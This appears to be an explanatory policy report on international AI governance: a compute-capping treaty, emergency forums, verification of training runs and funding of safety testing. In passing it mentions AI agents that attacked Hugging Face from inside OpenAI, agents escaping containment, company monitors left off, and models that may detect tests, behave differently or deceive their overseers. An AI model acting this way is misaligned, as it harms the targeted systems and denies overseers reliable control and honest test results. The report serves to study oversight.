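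AI companies own the models that a safety laboratory would need to study, whereas no private company owned a better accelerator than CERN's. The companies fear that visiting researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues note that some work, such as designing tests, needs only the access that customers have. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but they can often use an older, less sensitive model. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a system while colleagues are building it. Joint appointments would reduce this problem.

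"CERN for AI" sometimes refers to something much more ambitious, a shared laboratory that builds frontier models itself. Such a laboratory could end the race between national projects if it replaced them. Otherwise, it would be another competitor, and every member would want to be the first to use the laboratory's best models.

A safety laboratory could not stop the company in the example from selling its model. If the two had an agreement, the laboratory's researchers could spend the month before release trying to get around the safeguards, and the company could fix whatever they found. Without an agreement, the researchers would have to wait for the release and buy access like everyone else. If the shared laboratory had trained the model itself, its members would have no foreign company to blame or rival to inspect, but they would have to decide which of them, if any, could use a tool for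 breaking into the others' networks.

### A treaty that caps training

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the only binding international instrument on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which requires the states that ratify it to apply human-rights principles to AI. The convention doesn't limit training, and nobody has yet negotiated a treaty that does. Scher and colleagues have drafted one article by article, with precedents for most of its parts.

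Their draft regulates training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Companies could train models with fewer than 10²² operations without asking. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations. The 10²⁴ limit was below the frontier even in 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. There are precedents for setting limits below existing levels, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading powers scrap dozens of large warships.

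Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, the largest unmonitored cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the size at which runs would be forbidden.

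This margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is about nine times what DeepSeek-V3 used. The draft therefore also forbids research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the cap last.

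Only the United States and China would vote at first. They would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries could join the treaty and sometimes take part in discussions, but could not vote unless the Council admitted them. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

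The Council could require a violator to accept more monitoring or give up chips, and it could call for sanctions. If everything else failed, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first, and it would remain a possible target. The proposal cites North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

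The draft is weakest at handling distrust between its two main members. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of both, so either can block an inspection of itself. A formal finding that one of them had cheated would need the accused member's own vote. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical staff know. The only other safeguard is the threat of force between two nuclear powers. This might deter both, as it did during the Cold War, but a mistaken accusation would be far more dangerous than under the other types of institution.

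Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their numbers are guesses and that the political will does not exist. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and to gather all large chip clusters in known places, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more. Two other teams have proposed a global "pause button" for compute and a treaty that takes effect under certain conditions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the enforcement tools these plans need, such as meters built into chips, are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

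Whether the company in the example has broken this treaty depends on how many operations it used to train the model, because the treaty caps operations, not abilities. According to the paper, limiting abilities would be preferable, but operations are easier to define and measure. If the company used more than 10²⁴ operations, it broke the treaty before it ran any cyber test. If it used fewer and had approval, it did nothing wrong. Inspectors who noticed the model's skill at hacking during training could have ordered a pause. The draft is less useful once the model exists, because it concentrates on preventing training. Controlling the use of finished models would be more invasive, according to the paper. But the technical staff could lower the limit at once, which might stop the two rivals from training similar models.

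### An emergency forum

A forum that meets when a model crosses a capability threshold needs fewer powers than an inspectorate. Under the WHO's alert system, for comparison, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The director-general consults an expert committee, decides whether to declare an emergency and issues recommendations, which countries can ignore.

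The closest AI proposal is Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. She wants the European Union to launch an organisation of states, companies, researchers and civil society solely to prevent catastrophe. It would have a rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board that could meet within hours of a warning sign. States could veto the founding standards but not their enforcement in a particular case, so no government could block a decision to protect its own company.

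Bayer would create a register of licensed application programming interfaces (APIs), the controlled connections through which customers' software usually reaches a powerful model on the developer's computers. A company that broke the rules would lose its place on the register or its access keys, a penalty that would not depend on a court or an army. She acknowledges that developers could get around this by using unregistered APIs or running a model privately. The register would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI. Companies would also have to join first, and the EU hosts few of the leading developers.

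For the company in the example, a forum could act faster than any of the other bodies. The company's government would report the test result, and the members would meet within a day or two. They might ask the company to delay the sale and use its lead over rivals to let the makers of browsers and operating systems find and repair weaknesses with the model. If the company refused, most versions of the forum could only publicise the refusal, but Bayer's version could revoke the company's licence.

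A forum gives companies a reason not to test, because a positive test leads to a meeting and perhaps a delay. It therefore needs a rule that makes testing compulsory and someone to check that companies comply. Meetings could also become routine. If the two rivals cross the same threshold six months later, the members will meet twice more about an ability that is no longer new, so they may need to raise the threshold or agree standing rules.

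### Enforcing safety and sharing benefits

Countries without frontier developers have little reason to join a body that only inspects. The UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue showed that many of them want access to AI more than they want inspectors. Ho and colleagues therefore also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced systems and make them affordable and useful in poorer countries. One of its models is Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccines in low-income countries.

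The main argument for putting both jobs in one organisation is based on the example of the IAEA. It inspects nuclear sites, but it also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy, and many governments value that help more than the inspections. It keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for members that can't buy it elsewhere, so they have less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make material for bombs. Cheap and reliable access to good AI might similarly give a country less reason to train its own frontier model. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that a neutral coalition with advanced technology could reduce the fear of falling behind in the race.

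But the benefits may be hard to separate from the danger. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Separating the two is even harder with AI, because a single model can do both peaceful and harmful work and people can copy it. In the example, a hospital in a poorer member state might want the new model to find weaknesses in its own network, but someone with the same access could attack another hospital. A combined body would have to both restrict and distribute the model.

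The two jobs also need different habits, because an inspector has to be willing to offend governments and a development agency depends on their cooperation. If the only way to punish a government is to cut off its AI tools, teachers and patients suffer too, and officials may prefer to overlook the violation. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use a monitoring body to obtain the leading companies' technology. The companies and their governments would be even more suspicious if that body also had a duty to spread know-how. Bayer's argument for a narrow mandate applies here, because rival powers may agree about preventing a catastrophe but not about who should get what.

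Keeping the functions in separate bodies would avoid some of this. A country would have to accept the safety standards before it could use the shared systems, but the inspectors would have no part in distributing those systems. Ho and colleagues suggest such a condition, and Trager and colleagues would let either the IAIO or a separate organisation share the benefits. For the riskiest models, the distributing body could share results instead of access. It could itself run the new model on the hospital's network and give the hospital the repairs, making the hospital safer without letting anyone there use the model for an attack.

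The bargain would still depend on access to frontier models, which neither body controls. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, own these models, and their governments can interrupt access, as Anthropic's 18-day shutdown showed. A country that accepted inspections in return for access would want a guarantee against such interruptions, and only the governments that host the developers could give it.

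## How could a shared institution check that its rules are kept?

A government that limits its own AI developers will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and to find out without showing them its best models. Most researchers who study this problem start with the training of large models. Training them takes chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to find than software.

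### The size of a large training run

Suppose countries have agreed to declare every large training run, and a developer plans one that will take 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ a second. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, the developer needs about 160,000 chips.

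At 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $5 billion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so the run would draw about 160 MW day and night, roughly as much as 130,000 American homes. The chips also come from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms make the fast memory. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

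Satellite images can reveal a site this large, mainly because its cooling equipment is visible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images and missed the four smaller ones. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

The same arithmetic gives very different results for the limits that people have proposed:

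| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Prohibited above this in Miotti's plan |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 160 MW | The example above |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | Extra duties above this in the EU's AI Act |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | Prohibited above this in MIRI's draft treaty |

Satellites would probably miss the sites in the last two rows, so MIRI's draft has to rely on knowing where the chips are. That is why it exempts only very small clusters from monitoring.

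If better training methods keep cutting compute needs at the rate assumed in MIRI's draft, training a model as capable as the one in the example would take about 54,000 chips after one year, 18,000 after two and 6,000 after three. The power needed would fall below 10 MW in about two and a half years. Developers keep making their newest runs larger, so those should stay visible, but older models' abilities will become easier to reproduce in secret. For now, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four years to complete the example run.

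### A register of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of checking into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as compute needs fall. A register would give every advanced chip an identity and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Because few companies make these chips, an institution could track new ones from the factory.

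Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but about a million would still be untraced. Those would be enough for six runs like the one in the example, although there is no sign that anyone has gathered them in one place.

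An international register of AI chips would show who has them but not how they are used. It would also reveal companies' investment plans and the size of military purchases. No such register exists, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates one as feasible in the near term, and analysts can already use customs data to follow chip shipments. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes checks on where chips are and who uses them that would help the United States enforce its export controls. Governments could therefore build part of the register for their own purposes before any treaty.

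Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that the security on current chips wouldn't withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

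### Declarations and inspections

Under most of the proposals, companies or governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would visit to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology, though inspectors would need permission to enter.

Rules that use compute thresholds currently depend on figures that developers report themselves. An inspector can check a declared number of chips, but not what they are computing, because most chips that run a finished model for customers can also train a new one. Inspectors would also learn about a site's layout, security and capacity. The operator would have many customers' secrets to protect, since a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as an AI developer.

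Someone also has to decide which sites to inspect. Governments may hesitate to accuse a country that has a powerful ally, as with the unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons. Uppsala University (2026) proposes a monitoring network that would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and could trigger an inspection automatically when it found an anomaly, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

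Automatic triggers would need to be very accurate. In tests with cooperative operators, software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy. If it did equally well under a treaty and wrongly flagged 5% of honest sites, the institution would have to investigate 50 false alarms for every 1,000 honest data centres, perhaps to find one cheat. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325, and the number has probably grown since.

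### Monitoring what the chips do

Researchers have proposed checking how operators use their chips through security features inside the chips and devices attached to them. A chip could, for example, count its operations and report the total. Nvidia designed the existing counters in its H100 chip for debugging, not for use against an owner who wants to cheat. Attached devices would record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. Companies could add some of these devices to existing data centres.

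*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes combining recordings of network traffic with recomputation. The operator declares what work the chips did. Devices on the network record the traffic, and the inspecting side chooses parts of the declared work to run again. Each side supplies computers that it trusts, and they compare the results. If the results don't match the record, the declaration is probably false.

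Inspectors need to rerun only a sample. If an operator has falsified 10% of the segments in a record, and inspectors rerun 50 segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If only 1% are false, that chance rises to about 60%, and inspectors would have to rerun about 300 segments to cut it to 5%. Sampling therefore works well for large training runs, which are hard to disguise as a tiny share of a site's work, but much less well for small violations.

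Sampling also misses work that the operator never declared. Inspectors would therefore compare the declared total with an independent estimate of how much computing took place, perhaps from power meters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, which is to record all the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster. The recordings are raw evidence of how the chips are used, but someone still has to judge whether the declared work follows the rules.

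The main advantage of these methods is that inspectors could check a declaration without seeing the model, code or data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University's security centre, argues that modern cryptography can already prove such declarations to an outsider. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proofs that reveal nothing beyond whether a claim is true are still too inefficient for large training runs. If one side built the devices, it could also use them to spy, so both sides would need to examine the design.

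None of these methods is ready for a treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is building a pilot of recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips, and that a government-funded team is trying to defeat the monitoring of another company, Lucid Computing. A rack holds dozens of chips, compared with 160,000 in the example. A way to count operations on the chip itself could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, the abilities in the example might need too few chips for satellites to find.

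### Outside tests of finished models

Outside testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. Companies in Britain and the United States already consent to such tests. Cooperation between China and the United States was less advanced by mid-November 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the two countries planned to discuss sharing test methods and that their mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet working.

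Tests can reveal secrets on both sides. Testers may learn about a model's unpublished abilities or, with deeper access, copy its weights, while the developer may learn which attacks a government's experts know how to test for. Testers also need to make sure that the tested model is the one in use. MIRI suggests running tests in a protected part of a chip that could confirm the two models' weights are identical, though states might attack that protection. Buying access to the public product is simpler, but it reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

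Limits on what a model can do are harder to check than limits on how much computation is used to train it. Inspectors can count operations during training, but abilities often emerge only afterwards and depend on the instructions, tools and time a model gets. A modest amount of further training can also add an ability. Testers would have to retest a model whenever it changed, and governments would have to agree on what counts as passing.

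A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Suppose a model can complete an attack once in every 1,000 attempts on average. If testers try 500 times, there is a 61% chance that it will never succeed. A criminal who makes 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Arms control has usually relied on physical differences between weapons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which had identical first stages, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from their warheads. Two copies of an AI model, however, can run on the same chips and use the same power even if a little extra training has removed one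 copy's safeguards.

Training limits avoid these problems, but they measure danger only indirectly and reveal little about how a company runs its agents. Checking a containment standard, which the 400 scientists requested in October, would be more like METR's six days at OpenAI than counting chips. Inspectors would have to read transcripts, interview staff and see whether the company's monitors were on.

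### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. Three are technical and use features on the chips, recordings of the traffic between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation.

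An insider can explain what a project is for and reveal a data centre that the government never declared. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%, so larger projects are harder to keep secret. But the calculation assumes that people decide independently, and a threat from the state could silence them all. Even in the United States, nearly a quarter of the AI employees who first signed the July letter withheld their names.

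Whistleblower programmes already exist in other industries, although none covers an international agreement on AI. They can protect secrets if staff report only violations and use a confidential channel. Interviews are easy to arrange, but a country might suspect the interviewers of seeking trade secrets, and skilled liars could deceive them.

Intelligence agencies can use satellites, intercepted messages and informants without the permission of the country they are watching, so they may be the only way to find a hidden site in a country that refuses inspections. But a government that shares its evidence may expose its sources, and other governments may not believe evidence they cannot examine. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the claim proved false. Few countries have agencies able to watch a major power, so an institution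 that relied on national intelligence would depend on its strongest members. It would still benefit from tips that its own inspectors could check.

### How much inspection would rivals accept?

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better verification can create new obstacles to an agreement. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections were needed because scientists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two governments had other differences, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

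Daley thinks this dilemma is worse for AI. More access gives inspectors more confidence but exposes more secrets. Limiting access leaves doubts, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps them infer secrets from the same records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) similarly argues that, in arms control generally, better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreement easier.

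The best reply is to narrow both what inspectors see and what they check. Recomputation, if it works, could let inspectors learn only whether a declaration is true, and Baker and colleagues would restrict checks to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also conclude that verification is probably feasible even if countries need it very soon, but they add that most of the methods they examine need years of research. This reply is convincing for declared data centres but does much less to help inspectors find hidden ones.

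NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, objects that China wants an AI agreement because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. It compares this to Soviet behaviour during the Cold War. The Soviet Union did cheat, but its record also shows the value of checks. It ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 treaty that had no inspectors. When it built an illegal radar station at Krasnoyarsk, American satellites found it, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation.

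Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the earlier game between two developers, a penalty of 40 points was enough if inspectors caught more than 37.5% of cheats. If each of the six layers had only a 10% chance of catching a violation, and the layers worked independently, together they would catch 47%. But if each also wrongly accused 5% of honest developers, together they would accuse 26%, and cheating would add too little to a developer's risk of a penalty to deter it. An alarm in one layer should therefore lead to a closer inspection, not directly to a penalty. The layers also may not be independent, since a determined government could defeat several at once.

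Daley's other objection is harder to answer. A country that expects a permanent lead in AI may not want rivals to see what it is doing, even if inspections are cheap and perfectly discreet. Better monitoring would not give it a reason to accept limits. Daley thinks an agreement is more likely when neither side is sure its lead will last, and he suggests requiring advance notice of large training runs while allowing both sides to continue. The 1963 treaty also covered less than its negotiators had wanted, banning the tests that each side could detect from outside.

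## What needs paying for, and who pays now?

Even a narrow agreement, such as one that only requires advance notice of large training runs, needs staff to receive and check the notices. Other parts of a safe transition cost more. Someone has to pay for research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, for testing models, for protecting them from theft and for responding when an agent escapes. An international secretariat with inspectors would also need a budget, as would programs to train experts in countries that lack them. Governments publish what they spend on some of this. The AI companies probably spend the most, and they disclose very little.

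### Testing models

Britain appears to spend the most on testing of the governments that publish a figure. In October 2025 DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, put the AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, to "maintain current operations". This was a 9% cut before inflation, while the models would keep improving. The budget for those four years was about 0.4% of what the ministry planned to spend on research and development over the same period. It covers tests of models before release, in-house research and, according to the UK AI Security Institute, more than £15 million in grants.

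The government changed course a year later and promised the institute another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

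The United States, which has most of the frontier developers, spends far less. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The centre's parent agency, NIST, had asked Congress to raise that budget from $11 million to $28 million in the financial year that began in October, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Other countries' institutes are also small. Canada gave its own C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024.

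Testing agents costs more than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that evaluators used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now need to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the analysis alone used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. The American centre's whole budget would cover about 25 such analyses.

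Anthropic's reported deal with Accenture, at $200 million a year, exceeds both governments' spending on testing and is about two and a half times the British institute's planned budget. So there is money for testing, but the company that controls the largest known sum is one whose own systems need testing.

### Security and incident response

Headline figures for "AI security" cover several kinds of spending. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security in Britain's October 2026 Budget. The AI Security Institute gets £120 million of that. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, £70 million to a centre that looks for weaknesses in national infrastructure, and £60 million to cyber defence. Those last three sums would help Britain withstand attacks that use AI, but would not help establish whether a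 particular model is safe.

One item does respond directly to the events of July. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that Britain will spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Such a unit could have helped Hugging Face trace the attack, but it would still need cooperation from American companies, which would usually hold the relevant records.

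Developers pay most of the cost of protecting model weights from thieves and spies. They have a strong commercial reason to do so, because a stolen model is a lost investment. But they will probably spend less than the risk to everyone else justifies, because the developer loses some customers in a theft, while the thief may use the model against people who never bought anything from the developer.

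### Research by companies and donors

No leading developer regularly publishes a safety spending figure that outsiders could compare with a rival's. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A company that counts this work can report a larger safety budget than one that counts only research with no commercial use. Safety measures can also cause delays that no safety budget would include, as when OpenAI paused training after the July attack.

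Companies give much less money to outside researchers, but the figures are easier to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, launched an AI Safety Fund that year with just over $10 million from its members and several philanthropists. That is about what the American centre spends in one year. The Alignment Project, a larger grant scheme run by Britain's institute, has more than £27 million in funding, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

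Companies also give in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and a laboratory that builds its work around them may find it hard to change supplier.

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) estimated that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes of all kinds between 2018 and 2023. About a third of this, or roughly $17 million a year, went to governance and policy. Harris and Deb call this a rough floor because the database they used has gaps and they left out corporate giving. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been the largest donor to technical safety research. In early 2025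 it offered about $40 million in a single call for proposals.

The OpenAI Foundation could far outspend all of them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, this non-profit received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI, but did not say at the time how much would go to each or by when. The whole sum would cover the IAEA's regular budget for about 50 years, but most of it could go to health and none to AI inspectors. The foundation's wealth also depends on the value of OpenAI, which safety rules might slow down.

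### What an international body costs

The budgets of existing organisations show roughly what the kinds of body that researchers have proposed for AI might cost. The table compares recent budgets, in round figures, with the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The Financial Times put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $725 billion, or $83 million an hour, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised theirs.

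| Body | Annual budget | Roughly, in dollars | Time the four companies need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| American testing centre | $10 million | $10 million | 7 minutes |
| IPCC | 10 million Swiss francs | $12 million | 9 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, before the extra money | £60 million | $80 million | 1 hour |
| OPCW | €80 million | $95 million | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| IAEA, regular budget | just over €400 million | $500 million | 6 hours |
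| CERN | 1.2 billion Swiss francs | $1.5 billion | 18 hours |

The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because their capital spending buys buildings and chips that will last for years, and some of those will be used for work unrelated to frontier models. Still, the proportions would look much the same if only a tenth of the $725 billion counted.

The IPCC is cheap because it doesn't pay its scientists, and governments cover many of their costs. The UN's Panel on AI has to be cheap too, since it has no dedicated budget. A panel that publishes once a year can manage this way, but it would be harder for one that must investigate incidents within weeks, as the Panel did in September.

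The IAEA is the better guide to the cost of inspectors. It spends roughly €150 million a year checking nuclear material, or a little over €200,000 for each of the 700 or so facilities it monitors. At that price, inspecting every data centre above 10 megawatts would cost between €70 million and €280 million a year, using the 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites. AI inspections could cost more per site, because rerunning part of a developer's work takes chips as well as people. But most large data centres don't train frontier models, so inspectors could visit many of them rarely. Either way, the yearly cost would be about what the four companies planned to spend in a few hours.

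A joint laboratory would be much more expensive if it built frontier models itself. The 160,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run cost about $5 billion, more than three years of CERN's budget. A laboratory limited to safety research could operate with far fewer chips, especially if companies let it study models they had already trained.

Expertise for countries without frontier developers has no comparable source of money, only the capacity fund that Guterres has proposed.

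### Why each payer waits for the others

Published safety research is a global public good, because one country can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid. If a British laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect models that deceive their overseers, a Brazilian bank benefits as much as a British one.

Suppose the first $100 million spent on safety research in a year would avoid $1 billion of expected damage worldwide, and each further $100 million would avoid half as much as the one before. Suppose too that each country's share of the damage equals its share of the world economy, which is about 25% for the United States, 17% for China and 3% for Britain. Apart from these approximate shares, the figures are invented.

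| Spending | Damage avoided worldwide | Value to the US | Value to China | Value to Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100m | $1,000m | $250m | $170m | $30m |
| Next $100m | $500m | $125m | $85m | $15m |
| Next $100m | $250m | $63m | $43m | $8m |
| Next $100m | $125m | $31m | $21m | $4m |
| Next $100m | $63m | $16m | $11m | $2m |

The world gains from spending $400 million, since even the fourth $100 million avoids $125 million of damage. But no country would spend that much alone. The United States would pay for the first $200 million and stop, because the next $100 million is worth only $63 million to it. China and Britain would then pay nothing. China would fund the first $100 million if no one else did, so the United States has a reason to wait and see whether it will. If both governments wait, the research starts late or not at all.

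This explains the shortfall, but it predicts the wrong payer. It implies that Britain would contribute nothing, yet Britain's institute has eight times the budget of the American one. Britain probably pays because testing gives it benefits that it doesn't share with everyone, including early knowledge of what new models can do, influence over other countries' standards, and a reason for AI companies to open offices in London. The American government may also believe that its companies will pay for enough testing themselves, or that the danger is smaller than Britain thinks.

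Containment is different because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Once the other developers are competent, a dollar spent bringing the worst laboratory up to standard achieves more than another dollar spent on the best one. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for expertise abroad, at least in countries where someone might build or host a dangerous model.

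Even compulsory payments don't fully solve the problem, because a government can refuse to pay. Harris and Deb note that in 1997 the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues. A donor can fill a gap that governments leave, but the organisation then depends on that donor staying interested. The Gates Foundation gave $531 million to the World Health Organization's 2018–2019 budget, more than any other contributor except the United States.

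### The one-third proposal

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, is the best-known proposal for how much to spend. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, and argued that this spending should be comparable to spending on making AI more capable. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

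The article came out a day before the Seoul summit, but the voluntary commitments companies made there set no share of spending. No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third rule since, and no government has made it law. The closest thing to it was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both its leaders resigned, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much.

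A company can also appear to meet a target for safety's share of its budget without spending that much. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on research, with $8 billion going to compute and $2 billion to staff. If a third of its research staff work on safety but use only 5% of the compute, the company can truthfully report the one-third figure while spending only about $1.1 billion, or 11% of the budget, on safety. An auditor would need access to the accounts and an agreed definition of safety work to detect this, and neither exists.

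The proposal is also dated in another way. A common complaint in 2024 was that developers neglected safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI already had monitors for its agents but did not run them on the tests that went wrong, and spending a third of its budget on safety research would not have prevented that.

### Is money what is missing?

The American centre is the clearest case where more money would not be enough. AP reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned in October to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House. A budget of $28 million would pay for more tests, but the public might not see the results.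 Some people told AP, however, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Independent evaluators depend on access to models, whatever their budget. AP notes that AI companies can restrict evaluators or stop using them. Funding helps a little, since only well-funded institutes can hire testers who find flaws worth fixing, and companies have more reason to cooperate with those testers. But it doesn't help when a company doesn't want outsiders to see a model.

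The shortage of skilled people is harder to judge. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), compared today's testers with the factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833, when four men were responsible for thousands of mills. If half of an extra £40 million a year went on staff at £150,000 each, including overheads, his institute could hire more than 130 people and double its technical team. Finding them would probably be harder than paying them, because AI companies recruit from the same small pool and can offer shares and much higher salaries. Training new researchers takes years, which is a reason to fund it before an emergency.

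AI may ease that shortage. METR's investigators already left most of their reading to AI agents. If agents take over more of the work of safety research, a research group's output will depend more on how much compute it can buy and less on how many people it can hire. Money would then matter more, and groups without it would fall further behind the companies. But the investigators did not fully trust those agents, and a safety researcher who relies on a model to detect deception has to consider whether that model might deceive too.

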